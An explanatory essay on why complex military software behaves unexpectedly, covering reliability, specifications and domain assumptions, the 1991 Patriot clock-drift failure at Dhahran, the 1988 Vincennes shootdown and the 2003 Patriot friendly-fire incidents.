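# Complex military software: why it behaves unexpectedly and why rare failures can dominate its risk

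## What does it mean for military software to be unpredictable?

Armed forces use software to find targets, aim and fire weapons, steer vehicles and plan operations. Many of these programs are very large, and occasionally one does something that neither its builders nor its users intended, sometimes after years without problems. Engineers and ethicists call such software unpredictable, a word that covers several different conditions.

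Four kinds of system matter most here. Air-defence systems detect objects in the sky, classify them and shoot down the hostile ones. Some need very little human help. *Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009) points out that the US Navy's Phalanx gun, a ship's last defence against incoming missiles, seems to make its attack decisions without human approval. Fire-control systems compute where to point a gun or launcher and when to fire it. Uncrewed vehicles range from bomb-disposal robots to aircraft such as the Predator drone. People operate the Predator from a distance, but it makes some decisions, such as navigation, on its own. Decision-support systems sort intelligence, suggest targets or plan supplies, and a person acts on the output. UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, lists logistics, maintenance, drones, cybersecurity and training among the military uses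 of artificial intelligence.

Some of these systems now contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Programs made entirely of hand-written rules can also surprise their makers, and did so before learned components were in use.

### One battery and its vocabulary

A hypothetical air-defence battery guards an airfield. It has a radar, a computer, a launcher and a small crew. Enemy missiles and returning friendly aircraft both fly towards the airfield, and the software has a few seconds to tell them apart.

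The *requirement* is what people want to be true in the world when they use the system: missiles do not reach the airfield, and friendly aircraft land safely. The computer has no direct access to either fact. It receives radar returns and coded replies from the transponders that friendly aircraft carry. The engineers therefore write a *specification*, a statement of what the machine must do given those inputs. For example, it might require the machine to label as a missile any object that descends steeply, flies above a certain speed and sends no friendly reply. In writing this specification, the engineers assume that objects fitting that description are missiles.

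A *fault* is a defect in the software or in its specification. Suppose that the routine for calculating the angle of descent gives a wrong answer when an object passes exactly overhead. The fault lies dormant for years because nothing passes exactly overhead. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a standard 2004 reference by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, calls a fault active when it produces an *error*, meaning a wrong internal state. In the battery, the error is a wrong angle in the computer's memory. Many errors don't affect what the system does. If the object overhead has sent a friendly reply, for example, the angle makes no difference to the label. A *failure* occurs only when an error causes the system to do something other than what people required of it, such as labelling a friendly transport aircraft as a missile.

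Avižienis and colleagues describe two ways a system can fail. It may depart from its specification, or it may follow a specification that did not adequately describe what the system was for. If a damaged friendly bomber dives for the runway with a dead transponder, and an air-defense battery applies its rule perfectly and shoots it down, the battery has failed in the second way. This is true even if the software did exactly what the contract asked for, although meeting the contract may settle who pays.

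*Reliability* is the probability that a system works without failure over a stated period and under stated conditions. A battery with a reliability of 0.99 over thirty days has a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing at least once in that time. Defence ministries track this figure closely. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), every major US system is meant to reach a set reliability before approval, but the military often fields systems before they have demonstrated it, out of a sense of urgency.

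The "stated conditions" in that definition matter a great deal. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, gave engineers a way to state them. An *operational profile* is a numerical description of how people will use a system: how often each kind of situation and input occurs. If situation *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of all cases, and the software fails in that situation with probability *qᵢ*, the overall chance of failure per case is the sum

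*p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃ + …*

The code largely determines the *q*s, while the *p*s depend on what the software encounters. In an invented example, the battery mislabels one ordinary object in 10,000, but one in ten damaged friendly aircraft with dead transponders. On exercises, one object in 100,000 is such an aircraft, and the battery makes about 10 mistakes per 100,000 objects. In a war, one object in a hundred is such an aircraft, and the same code makes about 110 mistakes per 100,000 objects, eleven times as many. A commander can therefore learn little from a reliability figure without an operational profile.

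*Safety* is freedom from unacceptable harm, which is different from reliability. The battery that shoots at every steep, fast and silent object may be perfectly reliable by its specification, but it endangers every damaged bomber. Designers of a factory press can make it safe by having it shut down when in doubt. That doesn't work for the battery, because holding fire protects friendly pilots but leaves everyone on the airfield exposed to the missiles.

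### Verification and validation

Engineers check such a system in two ways because it can go wrong in two ways. Lecture slides from UC Irvine, drawing on a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm, summarize verification as the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?"

To verify the battery, testers compare it with its specification. They feed in objects just above and just below the speed limit, with and without a friendly reply, and check each label against the rule. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* describes the standard of proof: the product must meet every "shall" statement, and engineers may show this by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. (NASA calls those statements requirements. In the vocabulary used here they belong to the specification.)

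Testers validate the battery by comparing it with what people wanted. They put real crews at the consoles, fly real aircraft past the radar and check whether the friendly ones would have survived. According to NASA's *Product Validation*, systems sometimes pass verification and then fail validation, which can mean redesign or even cancellation. To avoid this, NASA advises developers to describe early on how people will operate the system, and to keep talking to those people while building it.

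Validation also has a limit, because as NASA describes it, it focuses on the *expected* environments and operations of the system. If nobody on the project expects a crippled bomber with a dead transponder, the battery can pass without being tested against one. NASA's software handbook also calls for engineers to check the requirements under "off-nominal" conditions, meaning conditions outside normal operation. That helps, but somebody still has to list those conditions, and what they include depends on their imagination and experience.

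### Three senses of "unpredictable"

In everyday speech, an unpredictable machine is one that behaves at random, and some military software does contain randomness. Radar returns carry noise, a stray particle can flip a bit in memory, and two processes that run side by side may finish in a different order from one run to the next. If testers replay the same engagement and the battery gives a different label, randomness of this kind is probably the cause. Randomness is often the easiest form of unpredictability to manage, because engineers can measure it. For example, they can estimate how many radar returns will be noise, even though they can't predict which ones.

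A program with no randomness can also be unpredictable because it is too complex. A *deterministic* program gives the same output whenever it starts from the same state with the same input, so its behavior is repeatable, but it can still be hard to foresee. A well-known arithmetic puzzle shows that this can happen even in a program that fits on one line. The program takes a whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps, while starting from 27 takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. Hardly anyone could guess the second result from the first without doing the calculation.

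In *Robots in War*, Lin and colleagues reject the common belief that a robot will do only what its programmers told it to do. Teams now write programs of millions of lines, no member of the team knows the whole program, and its parts can interact in ways that nobody tested. In the battery, one team might write the routine that tracks each object from one radar sweep to the next, and another team the routine that labels it. When a missile and an aircraft cross close together, the tracking routine may swap their identities. The labelling routine then correctly applies its rule to the wrong history, and the battery fires at the aircraft. It will do so again whenever the same radar recording is replayed.

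The remaining sense of unpredictability concerns situations that nobody foresaw, which can arise even when the program is simple. Any engineer on the project could say at once that the battery labels a steep, fast and silent object a missile. After a moment's thought, the engineer could also say that it would label a crippled friendly bomber the same way, but nobody had thought of that case. When the cause is complexity, by contrast, people know the input but can't work out the output.

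So a fully deterministic program can be unpredictable both because it is complex and because of the situations it encounters. Research on military AI has settled on a definition that covers both. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can say what a system will do. An outcome is unpredictable in this sense if people cannot foresee it at the time of deployment, even if it follows logically from how the system works. They add that even a system with no detectable errors of design or development may produce "formally correct (but unwanted) outcomes" once in use. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, states the underlying demand more simply, that AI should do what people expect it to do, and for intelligible reasons.

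This is also why accidents so often look obvious afterwards. Investigators who know the input can replay a deterministic program and explain every step, but that doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen the accident.

UNIDIR (2021) uses the phrase "known unknowns" for failures of autonomous systems that are bound to happen but that nobody can anticipate individually. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote the study UNIDIR was describing, said at its release that all complex weapons fail, but that autonomous ones are unique because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unique" seems too strong, because the battery with its hand-written rule can also fail in unforeseeable ways, and could do so even if a human crew had to press the button. Autonomy probably does widen the range of situations a machine encounters without a person there to notice a problem, but this is a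 difference of degree.

### The first-generation problem

*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report for the US Office of Naval Research, describes the worry about surprises in the field as the "first-generation problem". New technology always contains errors, which its makers correct in the next generation. This is tolerable for internet software, because an early mistake does little damage and a patch repairs it. An early mistake in a military robot may kill someone, so it seems prudent to test the robot rigorously before deploying it.

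Lin and colleagues argue that although developers already test their robots, it remains "difficult if not impossible" to certify any robot as free of error, for two reasons. First, test sites may differ substantially from battlefields, which are more complex, less structured and always changing, so nobody can anticipate every contingency. Second, the program in the robot's computer may run to millions of lines. They point out that companies put commercial programs through beta testing, a round of trial use before launch, and users still routinely find new errors afterward. No one can run a complex program through all its possible uses beforehand, and they see no reason why robots should be an exception.

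The paper's first reason is about unforeseen situations and its second is about complexity. Complexity causes problems when parts of a program interact in ways that no single person understands. Length alone is not enough, since a million lines of code could in principle all be correct. The paper makes the point about interactions in a separate passage on complexity, not where it sets out the first-generation problem.

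The name "first generation" also suggests, a little too hopefully, that the problems will be fixed in the second. *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, argues that every repair and new feature can change a system's behavior in ways that only another extensive round of tests would reveal, and that no military can afford to test continually upgraded systems that thoroughly. If engineers fix the battery's overhead-angle problem, the result is a slightly different program with a shorter track record.

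Lin and colleagues wanted military robots to do better than human soldiers but did not require them to be perfect. They suggested that robots might fight at first only in zones of heavy combat that civilians have presumably fled, as a sort of training ground. Their comparison with commercial software makes it very plausible that errors remain in military software after testing, but it does not establish how many remain, how often they will cause failures or how much harm they will do. Makers of weapons may also test their software more thoroughly than makers of office programs.

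Two claims follow from this, and they need separate evidence. The first is that even honest testing leaves surprises behind. The second is that the rare surprises may carry most of the risk, so that a battery's expected harm depends less on its daily performance than on a few events that may never have happened yet. The first claim could be true without the second. Faults that survive testing would matter little if they only drew symbols in the wrong colour, but much more if one of them could make the battery shoot down an airliner.

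## How does a machine come to do what nobody intended?

The imaginary air-defence battery follows its specification exactly when it shoots down a crippled friendly bomber. The mistake lies in what the engineers assumed about air traffic over the airfield rather than in the software.

In *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson separate the *machine*, which engineers will build, from the *environment*. *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo student handout based on their paper, defines the environment as the portion of the real world relevant to the project. To get from the requirement (*R*) to the specification (*S*), engineers also need domain assumptions (*K*), which are what they take to be true of the environment whatever machine anybody builds.

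The design is sound if K and S together imply R, which logicians write as

*K, S ⊢ R*

*A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) calls this the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula. For the battery, R is the requirement that it fire at missiles and never at friendly aircraft. S is the specification that it fire at steep, fast and silent objects and at nothing else. K is the assumption that missiles, and only missiles, are steep, fast and silent. R follows from K and S, but the bomber makes K false, so the argument does not guarantee R.

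Zave writes in her summary of the paper that, for requirements, the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". The requirements (R) are about aircraft and missiles and don't mention software. Testers who compare the machine with its specification (S), however carefully they do it, never examine the assumptions about the environment (K).

K must also be free of contradictions, because any conclusion follows from contradictory statements. Suppose one team assumes every friendly aircraft sends a reply, and another assumes some damaged ones can't. An engineer could then use the combined assumptions to "prove" that the battery is safe, or that it is dangerous.

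Finally, somebody has to write a program that satisfies S. To show that the battery meets R, we therefore have to show both that the program satisfies S and that S and K together imply R.

### Where the argument can break

People may leave something out of R. In 2015 a SpaceX rocket failed during launch with a Dragon cargo capsule on top. Opening the capsule's parachutes might have saved it from crashing, but the command to open them was not valid after a launch failure. Apparently nobody had required the capsule to survive the loss of its rocket. The case comes from *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* (Prokop, 2024), a NASA collection of 55 serious incidents between 1962 and 2023. R may also be too vague to build from, which is a particular problem for weapons.

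The assumptions behind a program may be false from the start, or become false later. The Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight sequence in June 1996. Its guidance software came from the older Ariane 4, as Leveson recounts in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*. When a number grew too large for the program to store, the guidance computer shut itself down. The designers had assumed that only random hardware faults would cause such a shutdown, and that a backup computer could then take over. But the backup ran the same software, received the same number and shut down too. False assumptions about inputs have also affected military aircraft. Prokop lists a B-2 bomber that crashed on Guam in 2008 after its flight computers, working with missing sensor data, pitched the nose up without any command from the crew.

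A specification may be wrong even when the engineers know all the relevant facts. Mars Polar Lander had sensors in its legs to detect the ground, so that the software could switch off the engines. Engineers knew that the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, but the documents the programmers worked from did not mention it, so the programmers did not allow for it. Nobody knows for certain why the lander was lost. The most likely explanation, according to Leveson, is that the software treated the false signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

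The code may depart from the specification, S. In April 1999 an engineer entered a wrong constant into a data file for a Titan rocket. The rocket lost control of its roll and left a Milstar military satellite in a useless orbit. An independent team had checked the software before launch, but with default values instead of the constant the rocket would carry. Although the mistake was in the data rather than the program, the rocket still flew with software that didn't match what the designers had specified. Prokop describes a similar failure in 2015, when an Airbus A400M military transport crashed on a test flight, killing four people, because some software parameters were missing from the installation.

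Parts that each behave reasonably may do harm in combination. If an aircraft responds late to its controls, a pilot may correct a movement, see no effect, correct harder and then have to correct back the other way, so the swings grow. A test F-22 fighter crashed this way in 1992. Harmful combinations can also arise by coincidence. In 1979, US missile-warning computers falsely reported a major Soviet nuclear attack, and the United States began preparing to retaliate. Ding's *Machine Failing* attributes the alarm to training data that entered the system just as a circuit in a ground station briefly failed.

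Lastly, people may use a system in conditions its makers didn't design it for. On their first deployment, in 2007, F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line, which triggered a fault that flights on one side of the line would never have revealed. Their computers crashed, and the pilots lost navigation and communication.

These causes overlap. One could equally say that the F-22's engineers had left the date line out of R, since it is not unusual for a fighter to cross an ocean. Disputes about an accident's category are often disputes about who is to blame. Mars Climate Orbiter was lost in 1999 because a file of thruster data was in English units when the navigation software needed metric ones. The developers said that the specification required metric units and that they had overlooked a conversion factor in an equation they had inherited. If so, the code departed from S. The journalist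 James Oberg reported that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had never specified the units, in which case the fault was in S. Leveson points out that the official report seems to blame the programmers.

### Why military requirements are hard to write down

A civilian engineer can usually say what a machine is for; the lander, for example, should land softly. But a weapon's purpose includes legal and moral limits, and armed forces express many of these in rules of engagement, the orders that state when and how troops may fight. Lin and colleagues observe that these rules and the laws of war "leave much room for contradictory or vague imperatives", which could make a robot behave in ways nobody wanted.

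One example is the rule to minimise collateral damage. It could be read as forbidding attacks that would kill more civilians than combatants, or attacks that would kill more than half as many civilians as combatants. It also doesn't specify whether a force may kill one high-ranking combatant if the attack would also kill five civilians or cause ten million dollars in unnecessary damage. If an attack would probably kill four combatants and three civilians, a robot with the first limit would go ahead and a robot with the second would not, although both programmers could claim to have followed the rule. If a programmer took "minimise" literally, the robot would never attack, because not attacking does the least damage.

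Human soldiers use judgement to fill the gaps in the same vague rules at the time, but a programmer has to fill them in advance, possibly years before the battle and without knowing the target. Whoever enters the ratio has in effect written part of R, though a commander or a lawyer might have chosen a different number. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of research, repeats Zave and Jackson's warning that vague terms lead to misinterpretation. The remedy for most software is to define the terms, but here a government would have to state how many civilian deaths it accepts for a given military gain, which governments have obvious reasons to avoid.

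Rules can also conflict. Lin and colleagues imagine a commander who orders a robot to attack a house full of insurgents. The robot's sensors detect many children inside, and its program instructs it to minimise civilian casualties. If the requirements are that the robot must obey lawful orders and must not attack such a house, no specification can satisfy both. Somebody has to choose which rule takes priority. Otherwise, the robot's action may depend on the order in which the program happens to check its rules.

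This difficulty may be smaller than it looks. Lin and colleagues themselves note that the laws of war and the rules of engagement are already written down, which should in theory make them easier to program than morality in general. They also think the designers of a robot with a very narrow job may be able to foresee every choice it will face. A gun that fires only at missiles approaching a ship rarely has to weigh civilians against combatants, while a robot that patrols a city would have to do so constantly. The vagueness of R therefore matters more as the machine's job gets broader.

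K is harder to fix in war, because an enemy has reason to make it false. An enemy who learns the battery's rule can build a missile that flies just below the speed limit, or copy the friendly reply. On land, insurgents pose as civilians, and Lin and colleagues cite this as one reason some experts doubt that a machine can tell the two apart. One proposal would let robots attack only weapons, not the people carrying them. Critics answer that a robot might not recognise a weapon reliably, and could mistake a child's ice-cream cone for one.

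An enemy's reaction also undermines the formula, because engineers treat K as a fact about the world that stays the same whatever machine they build. If robots spare everyone who looks unarmed, fighters gain by looking unarmed, and the assumption that people who look unarmed are harmless becomes less true. The engineers would have to keep revising K and S together during the war.

Rules of engagement differ between missions, so someone must program them again for each one. Governments also keep weapons for decades and use them against new enemies in new places. Engineers designed the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, for a war in Europe, but in 1991 the Army used it in the Saudi desert.

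### Dhahran, 25 February 1991

Near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, it wounded 97 more, and no Patriot missile was fired. Six Patriot batteries protected the area's airfields and seaports. Alpha Battery, the one assigned to Dhahran Air Base, was switched on but failed to track the Scud. A congressional subcommittee asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether software was to blame, and GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) concluded that it was.

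The Patriot was originally meant to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, twice the speed of sound. To avoid detection, a battery was supposed to operate for only a few hours in one place and then move. In the Gulf, crews used it against Scuds, which flew at about Mach 5, and generally kept it in one place. Alpha Battery had been running for over 100 hours without a break.

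A Patriot battery's radar first searches the sky. When it detects something that looks like a Scud missile, the computer predicts where the object should appear next and draws a region called the *range gate* around that point. The radar then processes only what lies inside the gate. If the object appears there, the computer confirms it as a Scud and the battery can fire. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer filters out the real missile and the battery does not fire.

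To predict the position, the computer needs the missile's speed and the time. Its clock counted tenths of a second since the crew last switched it on, as a whole number: 1, 2, 3 and so on. The computer then converted this count into seconds, in effect multiplying it by 0.1. That is a trivial sum in decimal, but 0.1 has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal. Its binary digits repeat for ever:

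*0.1 = 0.000110011001100110011001100…*

The Patriot's registers, the small stores in which the computer does its arithmetic, held only 24 bits. GAO does not give the exact number format, but its figures fit a computer that kept 23 binary places and dropped the rest, presumably using the remaining bit for the sign. The stored value was then 838,860 divided by 2²³, or 8,388,608, which is slightly less than a tenth. The error per tick of the clock was

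*0.1 − 838,860/8,388,608 ≈ 0.000000095 seconds*

That error is about a tenth of a millionth of a second, but each tick added another. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3,600,000 times, so the errors add up to 0.3433 seconds. The same calculation reproduces every row of GAO's table, which is the source of the last two columns here.

| Hours running | Clock ticks | Ticks × error per tick (s) | Published time error (s) | Published shift of range gate (m) |
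|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 | 0.00343 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 288,000 | 0.02747 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 720,000 | 0.06866 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 1,728,000 | 0.16479 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 2,592,000 | 0.24719 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 3,600,000 | 0.34332 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The table's shift of 687 metres in 0.3433 seconds implies a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives the Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second, which would make the shift about 575 metres. The table seems to be based on a faster missile, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion. Patriot officials said that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent. Israeli crews had measured a shift of 20 per cent after 8 hours. Since the shift grows in proportion to time, it would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours and 250 per cent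 after 100 hours.

If the clock was wrong by the same tiny fraction throughout the program, it should have done almost no harm over the short gap between two radar detections. Over one second, the error would be about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves about two millimetres. The gate shifted by hundreds of metres, so the software must have combined the drifting time with another time that had not drifted in the same way. GAO's account does not explain where this other time came from. If different parts of the program handled time differently, the failure at Dhahran was partly due to how those parts interacted.

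K included the assumption that crews would not run the system for long, and the Gulf War made that assumption false. The lost digits of 0.1 are harmless for a battery that moves every few hours, since the target is still inside the gate even after eight hours. One can also call the cut-off number a fault in the code, because a more careful programmer could have avoided it even on that computer. Both descriptions are correct, and changing either the program or the running time would have kept the gate in place.

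The Army had two weeks' warning, because the Patriot Project Office in Alabama, which maintained the software, received the Israeli data on 11 February. Army officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual, because they assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for eight hours or more. They still confirmed the loss of accuracy, and they released corrected software on 16 February. But they didn't do the one-line calculation that would have shown, from the Israeli figures, when the system would stop tracking altogether.

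On 21 February the office told users in a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a correction was on its way. It did not specify how many hours counted as "very long". Officials had presumed that no crew would run a battery long enough for it to fail. The correction had to travel by air and road through a war zone, and it reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

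Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero and put the gate back in the right place. Alpha Battery's crew could have done it every few hours if somebody had told them to. Ding, in a study of procurement, says that the Army failed to prioritise the correction because specialists discounted the possibility of long running times. But five days from first data to released software seems quick for a weapon in wartime, and the more serious mistake was probably leaving the number out of the message.

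The office also lacked good information about how crews were using the system. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders declined to use portable ones for fear that they might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, which is how the fault came to light.

GAO found that the battery could not track the Scud, but it did not conclude that a Patriot would have hit it or that firing would have saved the soldiers.

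### How common is each cause?

Dhahran is a single case, so it can't show which causes are common. To find that out, researchers have counted faults, and the best-known counts come from spacecraft. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied 387 errors that engineers found while integrating and testing the software of Voyager and Galileo, two NASA missions to the outer planets. Of these, 209 (54 per cent) could have had significant or catastrophic effects, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo.

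The dangerous errors tended to have different origins from the others. They arose most often because the documented specification differed from what the system needed in order to work, or because people misunderstood how the software connected with the rest of the spacecraft. In Zave and Jackson's terms, these are mostly errors in S and K. ("Requirements error" in this literature usually means a fault in S.)

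Lutz collected errors found during integration, after programmers had normally tested their own parts against the specification and removed many plain coding mistakes. Those tests don't catch an error in the specification, because the code matches it. Her sample is therefore weak evidence of which mistakes people make most often. It is better evidence of which ones remain late in development, and that is more useful to know for predicting accidents. The teams found all 209 errors before launch, so none of them is itself an accident.

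Engineers find some errors in requirements only after the software is in use. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski examined changes to the requirements for the onboard software of seven spacecraft, made because something unexpected had happened in flight. Their related article, *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, concludes that engineers on such projects go on discovering requirements "into deployment and beyond".

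Leveson makes the much stronger claim that almost all software-related accidents, in aerospace and in other industries, involve flawed requirements or a misunderstanding about what the software should do. She does not say that such software "failed", because it performed exactly as its designers intended, though it did fail in the sense used here. She draws on Lutz's figures and on five spacecraft accidents between 1996 and 1999.

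Leveson's "almost all" is an experienced engineer's judgement, not a count, and those five accidents fit the claim only loosely. Ariane 5 and Mars Polar Lander support it. The cause of the Mars Climate Orbiter error is in dispute, and on the Titan rocket somebody entered a wrong number. SOHO, a solar observatory, lost contact with Earth for four months in 1998 after operators changed their ground procedures and made several errors in doing so. The evidence is also thin in places because, as Leveson complains, several of the official investigations implicated the software without examining how its developers came to make the error.

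Her case is stronger on the causes behind the technical ones. In all five accidents she found overconfidence about software and confusion over who was responsible for what. Before the Titan launch, the software reported no rotation, although the rocket on its pad was turning with the Earth. An engineer noticed the odd readings and left a voicemail with the contractor in Denver, but never spoke directly with the people who understood the software. Managers had halved their support for monitoring the software's development and testing because the software was "mature, stable" and had caused no trouble before.

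Prokop's collection is larger and more recent. In 85 per cent of her 55 incidents the software produced wrong output, and in the rest it stopped working. She judges that extra code could have prevented 40 per cent of them, and she traces the missing code to missing requirements, unanticipated situations and a poor understanding of the real world. Very few of the incidents she attributes to code or logic were simple mistakes, and none came from an operating system or a programming language. She acknowledges that the 40 per cent figure is a judgement made in hindsight, and it is fairly easy to think of a line of code that would have prevented an accident once it has happened. She also chose well-known incidents, so her percentages can't be read as rates for all software.

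The kinds of software fault found in spacecraft also occur in military systems. At least six of Prokop's incidents involve military equipment: the Patriot at Dhahran, the two F-22 cases, the B-2, the A400M, and the Titan carrying a Milstar satellite. She classifies three of the six as missing code, which is close to the share in her whole list, but six cases are far too few to establish a rate.

The proportions probably differ for weapons. False assumptions should be more common, because an enemy works to create them and because many different crews use each weapon in their own ways. Vague requirements should also be more common, since weapons, unlike planetary probes, operate under rules of engagement. But if weapon makers test their code less thoroughly than NASA does, more ordinary coding mistakes will survive, and faults in S and K will make up a smaller share of the total.

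Leveson has since applied her argument to the computers and communications that the United States uses to control its nuclear weapons. In a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), she writes that losses in today's systems come as much from people's inability to manage them as from technical flaws. Her examples are the Columbia space shuttle, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig and the Fukushima nuclear plant, and none involves a weapon. Dhahran would have been a military example of the same problem, because the Army had corrected the software nine days before the attack but Alpha Battery was still using the old version.

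## What do the investigated accidents show, and were they avoidable?

The battery at Dhahran did not fire when it should have, but air-defence crews have also fired at aircraft that were no threat to them. To understand these mistaken firings, it helps to separate what the software did, what the operators saw and what their organisation had decided, often many years earlier. Official inquiries have tended to concentrate on the operators.

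### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, where it had gone to investigate reports of speedboats attacking merchant ships. Its radar operators mistook an airliner, Iran Air flight 655, for an F-14 fighter, and the ship fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on the radar.

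The ship's combat system, Aegis, could automatically track objects, classify them and match weapons to them. According to Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing*, the Navy's inquiry, the Fogarty report, found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. Its altitude readings showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them like an attacker. The Navy and Congress mainly blamed human error under stress. They thought the crew had expected an Iranian air attack and had unconsciously misread whatever didn't fit, a mistake called "scenario fulfillment".

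Later researchers doubted this and put more weight on the displays. Aegis showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending. To find out, an operator had to compare altitude readings from different times, in his head or on a scratch pad, during combat. Someone may also have mistaken the airliner's range, which was shrinking as it approached, for its altitude.

Kristen Ann Dotterway, a Navy captain, gathered evidence for a stranger explanation, that the crew reported a real descent by the wrong aircraft. Aegis gives each object a track number, and the airliner's was 4474. The system may have automatically changed it to 4131, a number entered by another American ship, the Sides, and then given 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. If so, when the crew asked for an update on 4474, they received the Navy aircraft's data. The imaginary battery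 makes a similar error when its tracking routine swaps two identities.

Nobody has established which of these happened, but in each account the computer had the right information and the people deciding whether to fire didn't get it. The crew needed to know whether the aircraft was climbing or diving, so the ship failed, in the sense used here, even if Aegis met its specification exactly.

The missing indicator dates back to the mid-1970s, when Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, wanted the display to include an aircraft's rate of climb or descent. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis. He says he ended up screaming at his boss about the indicator. He also recalls that when RCA sent the Navy its software requirements for review, the Navy responded with one meeting of a few hours.

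This is one engineer's memory of an argument he lost, but evidence from before the accident also suggests that the Navy knew too little about how crews would cope. The General Accounting Office had finished interviewing people about Aegis testing by March 1988, so hindsight could not have shaped their answers. Its auditors found that threats in the sea tests came only from a predictable area, and that aircraft leaving the area alerted crews that a test was about to begin. The 153-page Fogarty report mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

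### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot responded by destroying the battery with a missile, causing no casualties. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the rules allowed the battery to fire at such missiles in self-defence. The British inquiry, which Ding cites, found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Patriot's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) system, which recognises friendly aircraft, should have protected the Tornado. But a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that IFF had performed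 poorly and that the problem had already come up in training exercises. Testers had also found before the war that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army had neither corrected this nor taught its crews about it.

The F/A-18 was lost in a more complicated accident, which *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes in detail. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look at each target before anyone fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the system could choose a target but not shoot.

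Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create such "ghost tracks". The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only meant the crews to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor flew to where the ballistic missile should have been, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

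If the launchers had been ready all along, the system would presumably have fired at the ghost track without any order. So the commanders' precaution did not create the danger, but it failed because it depended on one man remembering, under pressure, which mode the batteries were in. An Army board recommended a reprimand for him, saying he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

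Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents among Patriot's 12 engagements in the war, and Hawley counts two among 11. Both counts leave nine other engagements, so Ding's extra incident is apparently the F-16, at which no Patriot fired. Both shares are alarming, but neither measures the danger to a pilot flying past a battery, because neither includes the flights on which nothing happened.

### Why human supervision failed

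Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Switching to automatic mode therefore changes the operator's job from making firing decisions to supervising the system's decisions.

An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the rules for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There were fewer objects at that height to mistake for a warhead, and people would have tolerated a high risk of mistakes in a nuclear war. Patriot used the same rules in lower, more crowded air, where an ambiguous object might well be a friendly aircraft. Ariane 5 had similar trouble with the guidance software it inherited.

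Hawley's studies before Patriot entered service in 1984 supported the view that its automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first instructed crews not to use it. In 1991, crews switched to automatic mode against Scuds because ballistic missiles are too fast for people to handle each step of an engagement. There were anecdotal reports of near-misses with friendly aircraft, but no battery shot one down, and the Army came home confident in the system. It then staffed the batteries with less experienced crews and trained them less. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, but it had no effect.

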